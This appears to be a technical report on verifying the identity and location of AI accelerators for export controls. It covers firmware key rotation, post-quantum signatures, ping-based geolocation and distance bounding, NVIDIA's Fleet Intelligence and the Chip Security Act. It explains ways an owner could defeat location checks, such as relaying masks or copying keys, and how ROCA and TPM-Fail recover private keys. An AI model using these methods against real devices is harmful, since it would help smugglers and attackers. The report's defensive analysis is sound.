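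DICE, the scheme that derives keys in layers, gives a device new keys when its firmware changes, so a device with a firmware flaw needn't be revoked if its owner installs the fix. Suppose version 7 of accelerator A's second piece of firmware has a flaw that exposes its secrets, and the manufacturer releases version 8. Because *S*₂ depends on the firmware's hash, version 8 gets a new key pair at the next start, with the number 8 in its certificate. The verifier then rejects certificates for version 7. An owner who copied the version 7 key can't calculate the version 8 key without *S*₁, which the flaw didn't expose. AMD's server processors similarly derive an endorsement key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware.

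New firmware may still have to read data that the old firmware encrypted. The chip can allow this with a chain of secrets in which *K*₇ = *H*(*K*₈). Version 8 can hash its own secret to get version 7's, but version 7 can't reverse the hash to get version 8's.

How much the manufacturer can repair depends on how early in the start-up the flaw occurs.

| Where the flaw is | What leaks | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
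| Later firmware | *S*₂ and the keys below it | Install the patch and reject the old version |
| First firmware, if replaceable | *S*₁ and everything below it | Install the patch, then have someone with the chip in hand certify its new key |
| Permanent boot code or fuses | *U* | Revoke the identity and replace the chip |

The case in the middle row requires a visit because the leaked key can no longer be used to authenticate its replacement. The case in the last row is worse because programming a fuse permanently changes the chip, so it can't replace *U* with a new secret. New firmware wouldn't help, because its keys would still come from *U*. A designer could include spare fuses for a second secret, but an attacker who read the first may have read the spare. At $30,000 a chip, replacing 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion, so a regulator would be under heavy pressure to keep accepting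 keys it no longer trusted.

### Choosing an algorithm for the next decade

An accelerator bought in December 2026 could still be running in 2033. Its public key would stay in the register all that time, exposed to quantum computers and to any new mathematical attack on RSA or elliptic curves. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST, the US standards agency, will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

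For years, people also suspected that the most common elliptic curves contained a deliberate weakness, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the random-looking "seeds" behind them without explaining their origin. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Generating a private key this way would be disastrous, but it does no harm here because the seeds are public. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result, though about half of the valid seeds never became curves and nobody knows why. A planted weakness is now much less plausible, but an honestly chosen curve could still be weak.

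Less than seven weeks later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. The agencies didn't name the algorithms at risk. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, because the NSA's list of acceptable choices omits them but includes RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits.

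Designers can avoid 256-bit curves in new hardware without knowing who is right. Hopper GPUs already use 384-bit keys, but many TPMs come with endorsement certificates only for 2,048-bit RSA and a 256-bit curve. If that curve is weak, an attacker could compute the EK's private half, open the registrar's package and enrol a software key with all four flags set. Registrars should therefore use the RSA certificate for now. DAA is also in doubt, because TPM 2.0 implements it with pairing-based cryptography, which the NSA lists among the methods to look for.

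The main post-quantum replacements are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems of this kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is far slower against ML-DSA and ML-KEM than attacks already known. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that dimension at 256 and get stronger by adding more components. CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to ML-DSA and ML-KEM. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said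 it remained confident in its standards.

CIRG also advises choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme replaceable. Accelerator A could sign every report with both P-384 and ML-DSA, and the verifier could require both signatures to be valid, so a forger would have to break both schemes. At ML-DSA's highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes and a public key is 2,592 bytes, so the signatures and keys in a chain of five certificates would take up about 36 kilobytes, which a data centre's network can easily handle.

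Message size is more of a problem for TPMs, many of which accept only about 4 kilobytes at a time. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* adds support for larger messages in version 1.07 and defines which ML-KEM endorsement certificates a TPM must have. The March 2026 library specification allows ML-KEM for EKs, which suits them because they are used to receive secrets, not to sign. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* treats conformance to version 1.07 as the baseline, so buyers should ask for that version specifically.

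TPMs with post-quantum cryptography are only starting to appear. In August, Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM*, called SEALSQ's chip one of the first TPMs with post-quantum cryptography in silicon. By November, the wolfTPM software library also supported an Infineon TPM with post-quantum algorithms, according to *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026).

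Accelerators already in service are harder to upgrade. New firmware could securely derive an ML-DSA key from a fused secret, but only if that secret is independent of the old key. If the fuses hold only an elliptic-curve private key, an attacker who computes it from the public key can also compute anything the firmware derives from it. The boot code may also be an obstacle, because it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and often can't switch to a different signature algorithm. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how they would replace that algorithm, and choose another vendor if the replacement requires a new board.

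If accelerator A can support ML-DSA, the registrar should enrol its new key while P-384 is still secure. The old key has to sign the new one, and that signature can be trusted only while nobody else can forge it. Once P-384 is broken, an inspector would have to go to Gdansk and enrol the new key by hand.

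## Adding a timed challenge to check where the chip is

The register lists accelerator A in hall 2 in Gdansk, but its key would sign just as well in Kaliningrad, about 125 km away. The verifier can check the location without sending an inspector by timing how long accelerator A takes to answer a fresh challenge. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer means that the accelerator is close to the computer that sent the challenge.

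Engineers call that computer a landmark. It is an ordinary server at a known location, run by someone the verifier trusts. In their early proposal for IAPS, Brass and Aarne compared landmarks with other ways of locating a chip. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that rely on wifi networks or internet addresses are also easy to fool. Timing is much less precise, but the owner can't make a distant chip reply before the challenge has reached it.

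### The exchange and the distance bound

The simplest version adds a clock to the usual challenge-response exchange.

1. A landmark generates a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the host in Gdansk.
2. The host passes the nonce to accelerator A and returns the signature.
3. The landmark notes the time of arrival and only then checks the signature. The difference between the two times is the round-trip time (RTT).
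4. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier works out which places fit all the results.

The accelerator doesn't need a clock, because the landmark records both when it sends the challenge and when the answer arrives. Each challenge includes a fresh nonce, so the owner can't store signed answers in advance on a server in Gdansk.

In a later, more detailed IAPS proposal, the chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the claimed location. Each landmark sends the chip about 20 pings, or short timed messages, and keeps the lowest RTT. The owner has to let these messages through the data centre's firewall, which would normally block them.

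Let *d* be the distance between the landmark and the chip, *v* the highest speed at which a signal can travel, and *t* the shortest time in which the chip could produce its answer. The challenge takes at least *d*/*v* to arrive, and the answer takes at least as long to return. So

RTT ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *t*

and therefore

*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t*)/2.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Suppose the RTT is 6 ms and the verifier sets *t* to 0. If the messages travel by fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km away. If the owner might have a radio or laser link, the verifier has to use 300 km per millisecond, which gives a physical limit of 900 km whatever equipment the owner uses.

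Setting *t* to 0 is safe, but it makes the distance limit looser than necessary. If the chip spent 4 of those 6 ms on its signature, it can't be more than 200 km away by fibre, but a verifier that uses *t* = 0 must allow for 600 km. Each millisecond of signing time that the verifier doesn't subtract adds 100 km to the limit for fibre, or 150 km for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum.

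Using the average signing time for *t* would be a mistake. If the verifier subtracts an average of 4 ms and the owner finds a way to get a signature in 1 ms, a chip 300 km outside the calculated circle would pass.

Brass and Aarne applied the bound to real ping times to Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, the one-way time was 4.665 ms, so a chip there could be at most 933 km from Osaka, and they concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. From Shanghai, the time was 24.24 ms and the bound 4,848 km, so a regulator couldn't rule out China and would have reason to investigate. The Tokyo result depends on the signal travelling by fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same 4.665 ms gives a radius of 1,400 km around Osaka, which is just large enough to include Shanghai.

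### Where the landmarks have to be

Each landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Extra landmarks help only if they are in the right places. Suppose the verifier wants to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad with landmarks in three Polish cities. With approximate distances and *t* = 0, the fastest possible replies are:

| Landmark | Distance to Gdansk site | Distance to Kaliningrad | From Gdansk by fibre | From Kaliningrad by fibre | From Kaliningrad at the physical limit |
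|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | 10 km | 125 km | 0.10 ms | 1.25 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Szczecin | 290 km | 415 km | 2.90 ms | 4.15 ms | 2.77 ms |
| Warsaw | 285 km | 280 km | 2.85 ms | 2.80 ms | 1.87 ms |

The Warsaw landmark is useless here because it is about equally far from both cities. The Szczecin landmark works only if the owner is limited to fibre, because a reply sent by radio from Kaliningrad could in principle arrive sooner than an honest reply sent by fibre from Gdansk. The Gdansk landmark works whether the owner uses fibre or radio. If it gets a signed reply in under 0.83 ms, accelerator A isn't in Kaliningrad. To rule out the whole Russian exclave, whose border is only about 65 km from Gdansk, the time limit would have to be about half as long.

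Brass and Aarne give a general rule for this narrower problem, which they call anti-smuggling geolocation. A site is covered if its distance to the nearest restricted territory is greater than the bound. Most of North America, for example, is so far from China and Russia that a few landmarks are enough. Places such as Taiwan, South Korea and eastern Poland need many more.

Real internet traffic rarely reaches these minimum times. Brass and Aarne describe a packet that went from Moscow to New York by way of Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, an RTT of 356 ms limits the distance only to 35,600 km, a radius that covers the entire planet.

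Detours, congestion and deliberate delays by the owner can only add time to a reply, so they can make the circle of possible chip locations larger but never too small. A verifier can therefore treat a slow reply as a missing one, since neither shows where the chip is. But a chip that never replies quickly is worth investigating.

Many location systems get a tighter estimate than the physical bound by learning how delay normally relates to distance. In the later IAPS proposal, landmarks ping one another and draw a curve that about 95% of their measurements stay under. This gives much smaller circles, but an owner whose network is better than normal, such as one with private lines, could make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who broke into a landmark could also falsify its readings, so the proposal uses a calculation that still works when a fraction of the landmarks give false results.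 Against a state, the physical bound from a nearby, well-guarded landmark seems much safer than a good statistical estimate.

### The cost of a slow signature

The 0.83 ms limit in Gdansk has to cover the messages' round trip, the host's handling of them and the signature. A discrete TPM signs far too slowly for this. With *t* = 0, a signing time of 100 ms adds 10,000 km to the bound.

The verifier can subtract the TPM's minimum signing time, so the error that signing adds depends on how much the signing time varies. If a TPM always takes between 95 and 105 ms, the verifier can subtract 95 ms. The remaining 10 ms still adds up to 1,000 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance.

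| Unexplained variation | Added distance in fibre | Added distance at the physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km | 15 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km |

Taking the lowest of 20 readings reduces the variation for an honest owner, but it doesn't show the fastest time a dishonest owner could achieve, who might, for instance, run the chip above its rated speed. The same problem affects the small security processors inside a GPU. Somebody would have to measure each GPU model with each firmware version and establish a minimum time that the owner can't beat.

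### Commit first, sign afterwards

In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced distance-bounding protocols, which keep the signature out of the timed part of the exchange. Their method can be adapted to accelerator A.

1. **Commit.** Accelerator A picks a random 256-bit mask *m* and a random number *r*. It sends the landmark *c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*), which fixes *m* without revealing it.
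2. **Challenge.** The landmark starts its clock and sends a random 256-bit number *α*.
3. **Answer.** Accelerator A immediately returns *β* = *α* ⊕ *m*, and the landmark stops its clock. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, if *α* starts with 1011 and *m* with 0110, *β* starts with 1101.
4. **Open.** Accelerator A reveals *m* and *r*. The landmark checks that they match *c* and that *β* was correct.
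5. **Sign.** Accelerator A signs a record of the whole exchange with its long-term key, taking as long as it needs.

A purpose-built circuit can compare bits in a few nanoseconds. Even 100 nanoseconds of unexplained time would add only 10 metres to the distance bound, compared with thousands of kilometres for a slow signature.

The commitment stops the chip from answering before it receives the challenge. Without it, a chip in Kaliningrad could send a random *β* early, wait for *α*, and then claim that its mask had been *α* ⊕ *β*. The signature at the end prevents another device in Gdansk from answering with its own mask.

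Brands and Chaum's protocol exchanges single bits, so an attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in each round, and about a one in a billion chance of guessing correctly in all 30 rounds. An internet packet can carry 256 bits as easily as one, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing correctly even in a single round. But each mask works only once, because anyone who sees *α* and *β* can compute *m*. For the landmark to take 20 readings, accelerator A has to commit to 20 masks at the beginning.

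The masks also have to stay inside the accelerator until the timed part ends. Suppose the owner can read the mask *m* as soon as the chip picks it. The owner could then send *m* from Kaliningrad to an ordinary server in Gdansk before the timed part begins. That server would answer the challenge in 0.1 ms, and accelerator A would sign the record afterwards in Kaliningrad. The timing would then not show where the chip is, even though the long-term key never left it. So the circuit that generates the mask also has to compute the answer, and no firmware that the owner controls should be able to read the mask.

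### Why a TPM fits badly into the timed part

The TPM standard has no command for the fast exchange. The closest command computes a keyed hash of the challenge on the TPM's own slow processor. The host must send the command over a narrow serial connection, then keep checking whether the result is ready. If it checks once every millisecond, the checking alone can add 100 km of uncertainty about where the chip is.

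The TPM could sign the record at the end, as long as faster hardware both generates the mask and answers the challenge. If the TPM instead picked the mask and handed it to the host's processor, the processor could answer in microseconds, but the owner might be able to read the mask from the host.

Because of the binding problem, even a very fast host TPM would only show where the TPM is, not where accelerator A is.

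Timing the whole countersigned exchange wouldn't let the verifier detect a round trip to Kaliningrad. The total time would include the trip, since the host can't ask for the TPM's quote until it has accelerator A's report. But the trip takes as little as 1.25 ms by fibre, which is too short to notice next to a TPM signature that takes 100 ms.

A better use for the host TPM would be to turn the server into a local landmark. Approved software on the host could run the fast exchange with accelerator A over the expansion slot, where a round trip takes about a microsecond. Forwarding the messages to Kaliningrad would add an obvious delay of at least 830 microseconds. The TPM's quote would be evidence that approved software took the measurement. This could expose a fake card in accelerator A's old slot, which the countersigned design misses. However, this approach needs an accelerator with a fast-answer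 circuit, and an owner who could tamper with the host's clock or running software could still cheat. The verifier would also have to locate the server.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related idea in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. A smuggler would have to move all of them at once to avoid detection, though the checks don't reveal where the systems are.

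Brass and Aarne think manufacturers could probably add a basic timed challenge to existing chips through a firmware update, using the security processors already in NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The later IAPS proposal would put the chip's certificates in an on-chip TPM, but NVIDIA's current GPUs use the company's own root of trust instead. Most accelerators can't run the whole protocol themselves, so the server's processor would handle the connection and relay the accelerator's signed messages.

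### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines whether timed challenges would help enforce export controls. It concludes that they would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

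In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers required a location check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is probably because another ping costs almost nothing once the system is running, while another inspection requires another trip. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up on leads from pings.

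The scale of smuggling makes cheap checks attractive. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best (about 32 km, or 0.32 ms of round-trip time in fibre), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad, but not hall 2 from another data centre across town. Earlier results were coarser. The IAPS proposal cites a study that located servers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* reports that a start-up located an NVIDIA H100 to within 500 km, using Google's data centres as landmarks.

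The landmarks themselves are fairly cheap. Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen would cover the world, while CSET's range is 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Brass and Aarne very roughly estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both cost ranges, 500 landmarks would cost $1.5 million to set up and $3.25 million a year to run. New firmware and the staff to investigate suspicious results would cost extra.

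CSET also compared three places to put the code that signs the answers. Software on the host is the cheapest but least secure. New hardware is the most secure but doesn't help secure chips already sold. According to R Street Institute, CSET chose firmware as a compromise. Firmware can protect a key from an owner who controls only the host's software, but it would also have to protect the short-lived masks to get the accuracy of distance bounding.

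Better timing can't solve some problems. A ping doesn't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent accelerator A over the internet while the chip stayed in Gdansk. A data centre with no outside connection can't answer a ping. And if the owner copies the signing key, a server in Gdansk can give fast, correct answers without the chip. For this reason, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the hardware be recognised by its physical characteristics instead.

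### Congestion and false alarms

A busy network can delay a chip's replies until the verifier can no longer rule out a forbidden country. With a strict limit, this may routinely happen to honest owners. In experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne found that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail honest chips in more than half of cases. A verifier has to choose between that limit and one based on the speed of light in fibre, which a determined state might beat.

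Using the lowest of several readings helps, because congestion only adds time. If each ping has a 30% chance of getting through without delay, and the pings are independent, the chance that all of 20 pings are delayed is 0.7²⁰, or about one in 1,250. Pings sent within the same second aren't independent, though, since the same congestion may delay them all. The later IAPS proposal therefore compares measurements taken over hours or days, and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

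APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) reports a test of a similar method for checking the location of web servers. Three landmarks around the claimed location measured delays in about 200 experiments. The method never accepted a false location, but it rejected 2.4% of true ones. The lack of false acceptances is encouraging but weak evidence because there were so few experiments. Even if all 200 had involved a false location, a method that accepts 1.5% of false locations could still have accepted none.

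Suppose smugglers had moved 1,000 out of 100,000 chips and the system caught every one. With a 2.4% rejection rate, the other 99,000 chips would produce about 2,376 false alarms in each round, so only about 30% of the alarms would be real. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce the false alarms to one or two if the failures were independent. But a data centre with a permanently indirect network connection would fail every time, and the verifier would have to inspect it or install a landmark nearby.

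### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story in The Standard, describes optional software NVIDIA has built that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official said the result would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. NVIDIA stressed at the time that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

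On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that refuse.

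The tool collects three kinds of evidence.

- **Telemetry.** A program on the host, which NVIDIA calls the agent, records the GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors, along with details of the server, its network and its drivers.
- **Attestation.** The GPU's signed measurements go to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for the usual checks.
- **Delay.** The time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers gives a rough location, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also reports.

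The attestation relies on the GPU's own on-die key, so it doesn't need a TPM, and there is no sign that Fleet Intelligence uses one. According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. For older chips, the verifier would have to rely much more on what the agent reports, and the agent runs on a server the owner controls.

The evidence is also weaker if the agent answers the timed message and the GPU signs its measurements separately. The timing would then locate the host, but the signed report might come from a GPU elsewhere. To locate the GPU, the timed exchange has to include the GPU's own answer.

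NVIDIA owns the landmarks and also sells the chips. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Fleet Intelligence may still catch careless smugglers, and some companies will welcome it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia says his company would adopt the tool if that helped it get GPUs approved. New US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries with a higher risk of diversion.

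### The Chip Security Act

US law doesn't yet require location checks on exported chips, but the Chip Security Act would require them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House had included the act in the annual defence bill by 8 December 2026, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

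The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that pings are one of about four options and that any one of them would meet the requirement. Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose. A supporter of the bill, in the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says that companies would choose and the department could add further requirements.

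The chip industry's main objection is that tracking is untested and may be infeasible. That is now hard to sustain for rough, country-level checks, since NVIDIA is about to require some of its customers to use a tool that performs them. The objection is more convincing for checks that have to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues instead that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it. Location checks do leave that gap, but a regulator looking for smuggled hardware still benefits from learning that a chip has left the country.

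The R Street Institute objects that adding a communication path to a GPU's trusted execution environment would expose the data the environment protects, and that attackers could also target the landmarks. The risk to the data depends on the design. If the host relays the messages, the GPU needs no network connection of its own and only has to sign a nonce, which Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already do for attestation. New firmware could still introduce flaws, especially if it also has to handle masks and timing. Attacks on the landmarks could interrupt the checks or falsify the results, but a landmark doesn't need access to the data on the chip.

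Some critics fear that tracking would lead to kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAIS Action Fund adds that data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead of pings.

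Rehman supports inspections but objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. If the owner in Gdansk knew the date in advance, they could bring accelerator A back from Kaliningrad for the audit.

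## Attacks through software, timing and weak key generation

A fast, correctly signed answer shows where accelerator A is only if nobody has copied its key. Researchers have recovered private keys from certified TPMs without opening the chips, in one case using only the public key. They attacked TPMs and similar security chips, but an accelerator's root of trust also generates keys, signs messages and runs firmware, so its designers could make the same mistakes.

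### ROCA: computing the private key from the public one

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds *p* and *q* can compute the private key. For a well-made 2048-bit key, nobody knows how to find them with ordinary computers in a reasonable time. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find the primes for keys generated by an Infineon software library, an attack now known as ROCA. Infineon's customers used the library in identity cards, login tokens and TPMs, including devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates.

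A small chip needs a long time to find a large prime, because it has to test many random candidates. Infineon's library probably saved time by choosing candidates of a special form:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed product of small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × …), while *k* and *a* are random. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the primes in *M*, so fewer candidates fail the primality test. But *M* is almost as large as *p*, so each 256-bit prime in a 512-bit key has only 99 bits of randomness.

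As a toy example, let *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. If *p* = 227 and *q* = 499, their remainders are 17 and 79, both among the 12. Their product, the public number *N*, is 113,273. Its remainder, 83, is also among the 12, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. A quarter of ordinary keys would pass this test by chance. With the real *M* for 512-bit keys, the chance is about one in 2¹⁵⁴, and a laptop can recognise an affected key in microseconds.

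To break the key, the attacker uses a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which computes a whole prime from about half of its bits. A correct guess of *a* gives more information than this method needs, but there are far too many values to try. The attacker can therefore leave some of the small primes out of *M*, so that a correct guess gives less information but there are fewer values to try. In the toy example, leaving out 7 reduces the possible remainders from 12 to 4.

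Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a vulnerable 2048-bit key would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or cost at most $40,305 on rented computers, and half that on average. The work is easy to divide among machines, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) puts the worst case at 17 days with 1,000 rented machines. Nemec and colleagues generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, broke the 24 easiest rather than a randomly chosen one, and extrapolated from the time per guess. The extrapolation seems reliable because they knew the primes and could count how many guesses any key would need.

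An attacker can factor a weak key using only the device's public key, without access to the device. In a sample of 41 laptop models, 10 had TPMs that produced weak keys. An attacker who factors a TPM's storage root key can decrypt the key packages on the disk. One who factors the endorsement key (EK) can enrol a software key as if it were in the TPM.

Chromium's *Trusted Platform Module firmware vulnerability*, from the project behind Google's ChromeOS, concluded that targeted attacks were possible but large-scale ones weren't. Unlike most attackers, though, a data-centre owner already has the computing power needed. If accelerator keys had this flaw, copying enough of them to hide 50 smuggled chips would take about 3,500 core-years on average, or roughly four months on 10,000 cores. Copying 10,000 keys would take the same cores about 70 years.

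### Replacing the weak keys

Infineon's flaw was in the TPM firmware, but updating the firmware doesn't fix weak keys that were already generated. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) describes a repair in several stages. Administrators had to update Windows first, because if they installed the TPM firmware first, Windows could no longer detect whether the machine had been at risk. They then installed firmware from the computer's maker, cleared the TPM and re-enrolled it in every service that used its keys. Clearing a TPM without a recovery plan could mean losing the data its keys protected.

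Some makers had no update ready. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, suggested replacing the device, generating RSA keys elsewhere and importing them, or switching to elliptic-curve keys, which didn't have the flaw. Imported keys are a poor solution for attestation because a careful verifier rejects them. An elliptic-curve attestation key is much better, provided the EK used to enrol it is sound. Clearing the TPM doesn't change the EK, so if that key is weak, somebody has to replace the chip or re-enrol it by hand.

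A registrar can find ROCA keys without contacting any machines. Testing 100,000 public keys should take well under a minute. It makes sense to run such tests at enrolment and again whenever researchers publish a new weakness.

### TPM-Fail: learning a key from signing times

ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature scheme, uses a new secret number *k* for every signature. The device computes a public value *r* from *k*, and then

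*s* = *k*⁻¹(*H*(*m*) + *d* × *r*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *m* the message and *n* a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the private key, because *d* = (*s* × *k* − *H*(*m*)) / *r* mod *n*. Even partial information about *k* is dangerous. If an attacker has several dozen signatures and knows that *k* started with a few zeros in each of them, a calculation with lattices can recover *d*.

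In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found two TPMs whose signing times revealed when *k*, the secret random number used in each signature, started with zeros. An Intel firmware TPM and a discrete STMicroelectronics chip skipped those zeros, so they finished signing sooner. The Intel TPM processed *k* in four-bit blocks. About one *k* in 16 starts with a block of zeros, and the attack needed 78 signatures with such a *k*, so it took about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in total.

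| Target and signature scheme | Attacker's access | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM, ECDSA | Administrator on the machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM, ECSchnorr | Administrator on the machine | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM, ECDSA | Ordinary user on the machine | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM, ECDSA | Client on the same local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
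| STMicroelectronics chip, ECDSA | Administrator on the machine | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

In each case, the attacker got a working copy of the private key. For ECSchnorr, a related signature scheme, the researchers timed the TPM's quote command, which a verifier relies on. The network attack targeted a virtual private network (VPN) server that proved its identity with an attestation key in its TPM. The attacker repeatedly opened connections and timed the replies. Only one network switch separated the two machines, so an attack across the internet would probably need many more signatures.

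The STMicroelectronics chip was certified to Common Criteria EAL4+ under a protection profile that explicitly covers timing attacks. Not every TPM had an exploitable leak. ECDSA on a Nuvoton chip ran in constant time, and Moghimi and colleagues couldn't exploit the timing variation they saw on an Infineon chip.

Intel traced its problem to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released new firmware in November 2019. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip, which the researchers tested and found resistant. An operating system can also hide the variation by delaying every reply until a fixed time has passed. This would be useless in Gdansk, since the owner controls the operating system and can remove the delay.

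### Why timed challenges need constant-time signatures

A location service collects the data this attack needs, because each landmark stores signatures with precise reply times. If accelerator A signed 20 pings an hour, the service would collect 1,248 signatures in under three days and 44,032 in about three months. If the accelerator's signing circuit had a similar leak, anyone who broke into a landmark could try to extract the key from the landmark's records. Landmarks should therefore delete or round the reply times after estimating the location.

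The owner can send accelerator A their own nonces and time the answers inside the server, where there is much less noise, so they don't need the landmark's records. Sending fewer official challenges wouldn't prevent this. The chip's firmware could refuse nonces that lack an approved landmark's signature, but the owner could still time the answers to official challenges.

The best protection is a signing circuit that takes the same time for every *k*, which would also make the location estimate more precise. Brands and Chaum's method doesn't protect the key, because the owner can still time the signature at the end.

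A firmware fix may also fail to protect an existing key. Google's H1 security chip once produced weak ECDSA signatures. New firmware corrected this, but Chromium warned that an attacker with one of the old signatures could still recover the private key used to make it. A verifier's archive might hold years of such signatures, so accelerators with a similar flaw would need new keys as well as new firmware.

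### One error in many makers' TPMs

The Trusted Computing Group publishes working code with its TPM standard, and many manufacturers build on that code. This saves effort and helps different TPMs behave alike, but a mistake in the code can end up in chips from competing companies.

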